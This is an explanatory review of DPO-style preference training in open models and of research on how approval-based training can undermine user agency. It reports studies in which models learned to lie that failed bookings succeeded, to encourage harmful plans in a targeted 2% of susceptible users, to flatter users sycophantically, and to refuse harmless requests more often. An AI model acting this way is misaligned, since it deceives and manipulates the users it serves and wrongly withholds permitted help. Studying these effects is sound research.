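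*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary DPO with length-normalised DPO on an older 8-billion-parameter model. The best of 60 ordinary DPO runs raised the average benchmark score by 4.1 points over the supervised model. The best of 16 length-normalised runs raised it by 5.5 points, so the advantage did not come from trying more settings. But at least six of those 16 runs did not improve on the supervised model, and a high learning rate worked only with a large beta.

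Settings also transfer poorly between base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute needed significantly higher learning rates when it adapted the Tülu 3 recipe, which started from Llama 3.1, to its own models.

### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

The institute's next generation of models keeps the same order of stages but builds its preference pairs differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate a set of strong answers no longer improved it, but training it to prefer those answers over much worse ones did. For the reasoning model, the preferred answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. The developers call this delta learning because the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer.

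AMD's developers reused this data set for Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, also scored Olmo 3 at each stage, so the effect of the same preference data is visible in two models:

| Model and stage | Average of 12 benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, supervised | 69.3 | 81.9 | 43.0 |
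| after DPO | 69.8 | 77.3 | 45.9 |
| after reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 90.4 | 51.9 |
| Instella-MoE, supervised | 71.6 | 81.5 | 48.7 |
| after DPO | 72.7 | 77.1 | 53.4 |
| final model | 73.2 | 83.7 | 54.3 |

DPO raised one model's average score by 0.5 points and the other's by 1.1. In both models, it improved coding but lowered instruction following by about 4.5 points, which later training stages more than recovered. The drops were similar despite the different architectures, which suggests that the shared data or the loss function caused them.

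In the first attempts, DPO left Instella-MoE less accurate than the supervised model, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in an ordinary network. In Instella-MoE, a router sends each token to six of 64 subnetworks, called experts, and a balancing mechanism keeps adjusting the router so that all the experts get used. The developers had set that mechanism for earlier stages with far higher learning rates. DPO's learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, 1,250 times lower than in supervised training, so the balancing could change which experts received each token while the weights hardly changed. After DPO with balancing on, 54% of tokens had a different top expert than before, compared with 5% when it was off. DPO improved the model once balancing was turned off. The run used 150,000 pairs, a beta of 5 and three quarters of a pass over the data.

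Average scores can also fail to show harmful changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user, more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the increase.

### Apertus 1.5: DPO after reinforcement learning

A group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was trained in the reverse order, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before DPO.

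The developers took about 246,000 prompts from Olmo 3's preference data for its chat model and discarded the existing answers. For offline training, 24 models answered every prompt, a large Qwen3 model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the developers paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. The preferred answers averaged 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.1. The Qwen3 model had written 21.6% of the preferred answers, so the developers could not rule out that it favoured its own style.

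For online training, the current policy generated 12 answers per prompt at the smaller model size and 8 at the larger. A smaller judge scored the answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers again formed a pair. Beta was 0.1, and the learning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Online DPO alone was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the same settings did not work when tested on the previous 70-billion-parameter Apertus. They shortened answers from an average of 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. The overall average still rose by 1.3 points, so anyone who checked only that number would have missed the damage.

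Reinforcement learning had also made the new 70-billion-parameter model's answers too short, cutting them from 367 to 253 tokens. After online DPO, they were 231 tokens long. Offline DPO, with the length-normalised loss, a beta of 25 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, lengthened them to about 500 tokens and raised the chat score from 19.5 to 39.5. However, it left 10.6% of outputs degenerate, while online DPO cut the share to 2.2%. The developers therefore ran offline DPO first and online DPO second. The online run in this comparison used twice the final learning rate, so it may understate what online DPO can do alone.

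The scores before and after the whole preference stage were:

| Measure | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Tool use | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
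| Degenerate outputs | 1.7% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 3.3% |

The gains were much smaller on the held-out benchmarks, which the developers had not used to choose checkpoints. Overfitting to the development set does not explain the whole difference, because the held-out benchmarks contain no chat or tool use, where DPO helped most. During the alignment stages, both models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

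### What before-and-after scores leave open

A gain after DPO may overstate what the model would have lost without it, because the developers could have spent the effort on another training stage. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model was still improving when its reinforcement learning ended, so more reinforcement learning might have produced part of the 5.5-point gain.

Developers usually run controlled tests of the preference-training stage on smaller or earlier models. Xu, Turki and colleagues trained four versions from one intermediate 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. On the held-out benchmarks, the supervised model scored 49.3, offline DPO 50.8, online DPO 52.0, offline followed by online DPO 53.5, and a mixture of both 53.8. This ranking did not carry over even to the same model's final supervised checkpoints, where online DPO matched the mixture.

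Llama 3's developers combined masking, a likelihood term, fresh data and weight averaging, so someone copying their recipe cannot tell which parts are necessary. The developers describe the faults that masking addressed, but not how often those faults occurred with and without it.

Failed runs would be useful evidence, but few developers publish them. The Apertus team did, and its account shows that apparent instability can be a software fault. A further alignment stage after DPO seemed to harm the 70-billion-parameter model's performance in mathematics, so the team left that stage out of the release. The team later found that the two stages had used inconsistent tokenizer settings, and training was stable once this was fixed. In another case, the runs used to select the learning rate for online DPO had mistakenly sampled answers from the initial policy instead of the current one.

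The reports are also not independent of one another. Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and Apertus 1.5 share preference prompts or pairs, and all three depend on Qwen models for answers or scores. All three report that DPO helps, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from three separate data sets would be.

### Where direct methods stand in late 2026

Direct methods remain common in open models, at different points in training. Lambert lists SmolLM 3, which used DPO on reasoning traces after supervised training, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used length-normalised DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a second loss that classifies single answers as good or bad. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a DPO-style stage with an APO loss, after which the developers tried merging 16 checkpoints from the run. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages. The first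 brought gains but also small losses in coding and writing, and the second teaches the model to use research tools before reinforcement learning.

Other developers use DPO online, often with a reward model to supply the labels. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral applies online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve conversation, and removes the model's reasoning before the reward model scores an answer. In *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), the reward model gives the probability that one answer is better, so a slight preference has less effect. The Phoenix-VL developers stopped training when scores levelled off, and answers that never end fell to 3.8% of outputs.

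Much of the work has moved to reinforcement learning, particularly for mathematics, code and precise instructions, where a program can check the result. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as the main part of training recipes in 2025. In 2026, developers began to train many specialist models and merge them by distillation, in which one model learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to its own answers. Lambert also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

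Newer training recipes can still use DPO. Instella-MoE's developers trained a specialist model for instruction following, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 73.2 to 65.2. They then distilled the specialist and the DPO model into a final model, with the specialist as the teacher for instruction following and the DPO model as the teacher for everything else. The final model kept most of the improvement in instruction following and scored 73.4 in mathematics.

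OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that lets customers apply DPO to three GPT-4.1 models. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO fine-tuning, new users can no longer join, but existing users can still start training jobs for some months. Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning are ending too, so the closure is not evidence of a problem with DPO in particular, and it doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own models.

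The largest gap in the evidence is still how the leading laboratories train their models. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models whose developers do not disclose their data and training methods. Lambert thinks most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance than DPO. His opinion is informed, but outsiders cannot check whether the leading laboratories have dropped direct losses, still use them for some of their training, or tried them at full scale and saw them fail.

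## Evidence that preference data and user agency can conflict

People may like an answer at first but not later endorse it or benefit from it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship and gives the draft a thumbs-up. An hour after sending it, they feel that it didn't sound like them and wish they had written their own. A year later, they may be glad the relationship ended, or they may have stopped handling difficult conversations without help. The thumbs-up is an immediate rating, the regret is a considered judgement, and the effects over the year are later outcomes.

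Preference pairs record only immediate ratings. KTO can learn from users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, but users mostly give these before they have acted on the answer. This would hardly matter if immediate ratings nearly always agreed with considered judgements and later outcomes. To find out whether they do, researchers need some way to measure agency.

### Benchmarks of agency support

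In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. They test six behaviours that they think support it. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate user messages and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by meaning, and used the most central message from each.

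| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
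| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

OpenAI's o3 model scores each answer out of ten, subtracting points for listed faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit is falling but does not want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no next step, so it scored zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that the student add random variables to a small data set and watch what happened, and it scored ten.

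The version revised in 2026 covers 25 models, 20 of them from a first wave of tests. Anthropic's models support agency most overall but score lowest on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. On deferring decisions, Anthropic's models average 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%, while GPT-4.1 scores 3.5%. Newer models ask more clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on this behaviour, whereas GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from 89–94% for the Claude 3.5 models to 12–24% for the Claude 4 models.

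Supporting agency conflicts with the user's request in only some of these tests. The statistics student asks not to be told the answer, so a model that gives it away ignores an instruction. But in the tests on life decisions and social boundaries, the user asks for what the scoring penalises. Sturgeon and colleagues observe that xAI's models score lowest on these two behaviours and well on the other four, which mostly reward following instructions. This fits the idea that pleasing users and supporting their agency can conflict. However, the researchers did not ask users which answers they would prefer or compare models before and after preference training.

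People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 crowdworkers scored 900 of the answers, each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The o3 judge's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. A clarifying question may annoy an experienced user who left out a detail on purpose, and some people want an AI companion. For reasons like these, Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use the scores as a training target.

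HumanAgencyBench also scores only one reply at a time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulated six-turn conversations to catch problems that build up over several turns. It tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 809 measures of good or harmful behaviour, with six scenarios per measure. Overall, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The figures were 56.0% and 43.9% for agency and purpose, and 45.9% and 16.3% for learning and skill development, the lowest of any area.

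In one of these conversations, a model first gave a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the simulated user to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer. In another, a model asked for a student's own ideas but later wrote the whole essay. The simulated users had hidden goals that pushed the models towards failure, so the scores don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* adds that passing an agency test doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

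### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm to users' autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

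One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them to rank economic needs above conservation. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, even if they still understand the facts and know what they value.

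This definition is narrower than user agency in that it concerns what happens in a situation, not whether a person keeps their abilities. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A student who learns less because a chatbot did the exercises might therefore not count as disempowered.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Haiku's filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the study probably missed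 some cases.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up roughly 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. Signs that a distortion had occurred were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These two figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

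In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the user sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Outright fabrication was less common. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed that users were victims of coordinated surveillance or had a divine identity. When users delegated their actions to Claude, it often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Users asked for both kinds of behaviour, so an immediate rating is unlikely to be low.

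### How users and a preference model judged such answers

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed when the transcript showed that harm had occurred. Ratings were well below average when users had made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because the evidence of a distorted action often included the user's own regret, whereas people who believe something false usually don't know it. Considered judgement can therefore correct an immediate rating only when the person finds out that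 something went wrong.

These ratings do not show that users would have preferred a disempowering answer to a better one, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who seek support may also rate more generously, whatever reply they receive. However, the pattern held within each subject area, so a difference in topics does not explain it.

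Developers seldom train on raw thumbs-up marks alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers as a reward model does. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers selected 360 synthetic prompts that were especially likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common among the selected answers as N grew.

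Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model lacked the strong tilt toward disempowerment found in users' own ratings, but it did not reliably select against disempowering answers either, and it sometimes selected one when a better answer was available. The overall share would stay flat if the model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, or if they were higher for disempowering answers on some prompts and lower on others.

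The test also applied only light optimisation pressure. Picking the best of 32 answers moves the output by a KL divergence of at most about 2.5, compared with 69 for one of the DPO summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained. Longer optimisation might find answers outside these samples that the preference model scores higher. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The experiment therefore shows that ordinary preference training cannot be relied on to remove the problem, but it does not show that such training makes the problem worse.

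### Training on users' approval

Training experiments give more direct evidence about cause. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of KTO, the updated model held new conversations, a second language model playing the users rated them, and training continued on those ratings.

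The starting model had safety training and behaved well in most tests. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to win approval:

- **Therapy-style talk:** It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- **Bookings:** When the booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** It left out the risks when users were considering a harmful act for the first time.
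- **Politics:** It agreed with users' views, however extreme.

The ratings failed for different reasons. Users in the therapy-style conversations knew what they were getting and liked it, while users in the booking conversations approved because they couldn't see the error. More careful reflection might change a user's mind in the first case, but in the second the user also needs information missing from the conversation.

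Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of validation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why such a small group can matter, suppose susceptible users approve of validation 90% of the time and of honest advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of validation 10% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time.

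| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Validation for everyone | 11.6% |
| Validation only for the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting does not lower other users' approval, so training favours it however small the targeted group is, provided the model can tell users apart. A developer would see average approval rise by 1.4 points and could easily mistake this for an improvement. Ordinary benchmarks might not reveal the problem either. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

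The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues attribute the harmful behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO, and they saw similar results in early tests with a different training method. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour. The 2024 experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people. They don't provide an estimate of how often real feedback does so, because the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and used language models to play all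 the users.

An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o provided a related case with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

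The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It decided to release the model based on the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

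The case shows that immediate approval can mislead a developer at full scale. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several rewards rather than a direct alignment method, but DPO or KTO would have received the same signal if trained on the same feedback.

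### Users who report gains in agency

The best evidence on the other side comes from asking people about their use of AI over time. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work, and 12 gave a further interview.

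They most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They said that AI helped them finish tasks, organise their thoughts, understand their emotions and communicate with others. A smaller number felt better able to deal with institutions, such as a father in Singapore who had learned enough about autism to question his son's clinicians. These judgements deserve more weight than a thumbs-up because they are considered and cover months of use.

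Immediate ratings can also understate a benefit. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it failed ten hours before the meeting after repeatedly telling her that the work was nearly done. She would presumably have rated that conversation badly. Yet she kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A preference pair drawn from the failed task would reflect her frustration but not this larger benefit.

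Many participants had mixed feelings. One man was relieved that AI helped him analyse data at work but feared that he was losing mental agility. A woman who doubted her abilities kept revising emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for the wasted time. Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among vulnerable users, so the people who feel they gain most may also be among those at greatest risk.

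The study is biased towards satisfied users, since people who felt worse off had probably stopped using a chatbot every day. Google funded it, and several of the researchers work there. Beacock and colleagues distinguish perceived agency from material effects, and acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may come with a later loss of ability. They relied on participants' own accounts and did not test what people could do without AI.

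*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports on about 250,000 conversations rated on a five-level scale of human involvement. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. This is evidence against the idea that most users hand over their tasks. But the scale measures who directs the work, not whether the person's beliefs are accurate, so someone who keeps asking a chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory could still be rated as leading the conversation.

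There is less evidence on later outcomes than from users' own accounts, and it is less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. They also cite an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a real conflict. Well-being and willingness to repair a conflict are not the same as agency, but a rating given at the end of an answer could not have captured the effects on either.

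## Adapting the methods to support user agency

DPO and similar methods train a model towards whichever answers are marked as preferred in the data, so a developer who wants a model to support users' agency has to change what training rewards. Sharma and colleagues call for preference models that include empowerment as an explicit training signal. Developers could also judge answers by their effect on the rest of the conversation, set a limit on harm to agency, let users choose the trade-off between objectives, or train on something other than preferences. Most tests of these ideas have used simulated users or objectives other than agency, so the evidence for them is indirect.

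### Labels from where the conversation leads

A rater who sees only the next reply has little reason to prefer a clarifying question, because the question doesn't answer the request. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why language models tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. They changed the labels so that a reply's score depends on the exchange that follows it.

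Their method uses factual questions to which several annotators gave different correct answers, and treats each answer as what one simulated user wants. If the model asks a clarifying question, a second model replies for each user and a third gives the final answers. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way. Suppose two of three users mean one sport by "football" and the third means another. A direct answer satisfies at most two of them and scores 0.67, while a question that leads to the right answer for all three scores 1. If all three mean the same sport, both replies can score 1, and the label favours the direct answer, as it does in any tie.

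The researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. The table shows F1, which rises when a system covers the answers users wanted and falls when it gives wrong ones.

| Training | Replies per question | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, supervised | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, supervised | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
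| Always asks first, DPO with ordinary reward-model labels | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, DPO with future-turn labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with future-turn labels | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two DPO versions that always ask used the same candidate questions, so the gain of 4 to 6 points comes from the labels. Training was less successful at teaching the models when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask matched annotators' judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at identifying questions it could already answer correctly.

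The simulated users probably make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Asking a clarifying question first raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But GPT-4, which simulated the users, could see the expected answer, and the researchers rejected its replies only when they contained that answer outright. The remaining replies could still hint at the answer, which a real user usually doesn't know.

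Later turns can also show whether a user is getting better at a task. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected possible tutor replies in mathematics dialogues from human tutors and three language models. To score each reply, they averaged the predicted probability that the student would get the next step right and GPT-4o's rating on a teaching rubric, which rewards hints and encouragement and penalises giving away the final answer. They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

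After training, the average predicted probability that a student would respond correctly was 0.65 for the DPO tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The DPO tutor's rubric score was about the same as GPT-4o's. In one dialogue, a student had forgotten to subtract the cost of strawberries that a seller buys at $50 a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the cost of half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total profit. The DPO tutor asked only for 50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted probability of a correct reply from 0.59 to 0.84.

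A student's correct answer to an easier question doesn't show that the student has learned more. The rubric limits this problem, but it measures the quality of the teaching, not its results. The same student model supplied both the training labels and the final test scores, so some of the gain may be over-optimisation. Two volunteers who compared tutor replies without knowing their source ranked the DPO tutor's highest on average, but they hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06). Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test with real students, and say that doing so is essential.

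### Adding an agency score to the loss

A developer could also keep the approval labels and add a separate score for agency. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks whether to move to another city. One answer tells them to go, and the other asks what they would miss most. Raters prefer the directive answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4. An agency score a(x, y) is 1 higher for the question.

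If w is the weight on the agency score, the total reward is r + wa. The formula for the RLHF optimum then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{question})}{\pi^*(\text{directive})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{question})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{directive})} + \frac{w-0.4}{\beta}$$

Training therefore favours the question more than the reference policy does once w exceeds 0.4. The table assumes that the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability.

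| Weight on agency | Probability of the question, beta = 1 | Probability of the question, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.998 |

With a small beta, a slight change in the weight w nearly reverses the model's behaviour. As with ordinary DPO, a reference policy that strongly favours the directive answer can keep that answer more likely even when w is well above 0.4.

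The labels still reflect approval alone, so the loss has to account for the agency score separately. Solving the formula for the approval reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - w\,a(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

As in DPO, the normaliser Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With m for the usual margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(m - w\,\big[a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

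When a label favours the directive answer, the difference in brackets is −1, so the loss is −log σ(m + w). If 60% of labels favour that answer, the average loss is lowest when m + w = 0.4. The margin for the directive answer is then 0.4 − w, which matches the formula for the optimum.

This loss is a simple case of multi-objective DPO, which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The paper proves that subtracting a fixed function from the implicit reward doesn't reduce the range of preferences the reward can express. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) derives the same subtraction for scores that a designer chooses, such as reading level, but in training it handles these scores with an extra term that raises the likelihood of high-scoring answers in the data.

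The shift doesn't solve DPO's problem with one-sided labels. If the data contain a single label for this pair and it favours the directive answer, the loss −log σ(m + w) keeps falling as m grows, whatever w is. The agency score weakens the first update, from a gradient weight of 0.5 to 0.27 when w is 1, but further training still favours the directive answer. IPO handles this case better because, with the same shift, its best margin for the directive answer is 0.5 − w, so the agency score can still reverse the order.

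The agency score also brings back a learned scorer, which direct methods were supposed to make unnecessary. Any error in the scorer passes into the target margin, multiplied by w. The scorer rates only stored answers, so the policy can't search for new answers that exploit the scorer's errors, as it could under PPO. But the scorer also provides no signal about answers outside the data, where a policy trained offline may drift.

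### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weight such as 0.4 is hard to interpret, so a developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. Primal-dual DPO, which Wei, Guo and colleagues developed for safety, works this way. It uses two sets of comparisons, one for which answer is better and one for which answer has the higher cost. For agency, the cost could be how much an answer misleads users or takes over their decisions. The policy should maximise reward minus the KL penalty while keeping its average cost at or below zero, where zero is the chosen limit.

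The method attaches a price λ to each unit of cost, so the total reward becomes r − λc. It first runs ordinary DPO on the reward comparisons. On each cost comparison, let m₁ be the resulting policy's margin for the higher-cost answer over the lower-cost one, and m the same margin for the policy now in training. The second loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\frac{m_1-m}{\lambda}\Big)$$

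Suppose approval favours the higher-cost answer by 2, the cost gap is 1 and λ is 3. With enough labels, the loss is lowest when m is 2 − 3 = −1, so training favours the lower-cost answer. The algorithm then estimates the new policy's average cost, raises λ if that cost is above the limit or lowers it if below, and trains again. The first policy supplies the reward information, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It does need some answers labelled high-cost or low-cost to update λ.

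Wei, Guo and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the violation of the cost limit both shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds, apart from errors caused by limited data and poor coverage. They assume that some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit. The guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, so it doesn't cover a developer who releases only the last policy.

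In tests with Llama 3 8B, raising a fixed λ from 1 to 3 increased the harmlessness score from 5.6 to 13.6 and lowered the helpfulness score from 3.6 to 2.6. The supervised model scored 0.9 for harmlessness and −5.3 for helpfulness. A version based on IPO scored higher on both, at 16.1 and 6.2. Learned models produced all these scores, and nobody has shown that a cost model for agency would be as reliable as one for safety.

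The larger problem is that the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose 98% of users have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of 10. The average is −0.78, so the policy meets the limit while seriously harming a small group. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting when they trained on approval. A separate limit for each vulnerable group would help, but only if the developer can identify the groups. Requiring every answer to stay within the limit would be stricter, but Wei, Guo and colleagues consider that problem too hard to solve with neural networks.

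### Letting users set the trade-off

Multi-objective DPO can produce a range of policies for users to choose from. Zhou and colleagues give the objectives weights that add up to one and train a separate policy for each combination of weights. In the worked example, the order would flip when the agency weight passed 0.29, because approval's weight falls as agency's rises. On safety data and long factual answers, their policies matched or beat the trade-offs from multi-objective RLHF, and each took less than a third of the computing time to train.

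In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked when users need such a choice. They measured how often two objectives favour different answers in the same pair. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 3% of pairs, and one policy improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, and users had to give up some of one to get more of the other. This suggests measuring how often agency conflicts with approval in a developer's own data before adding a control.

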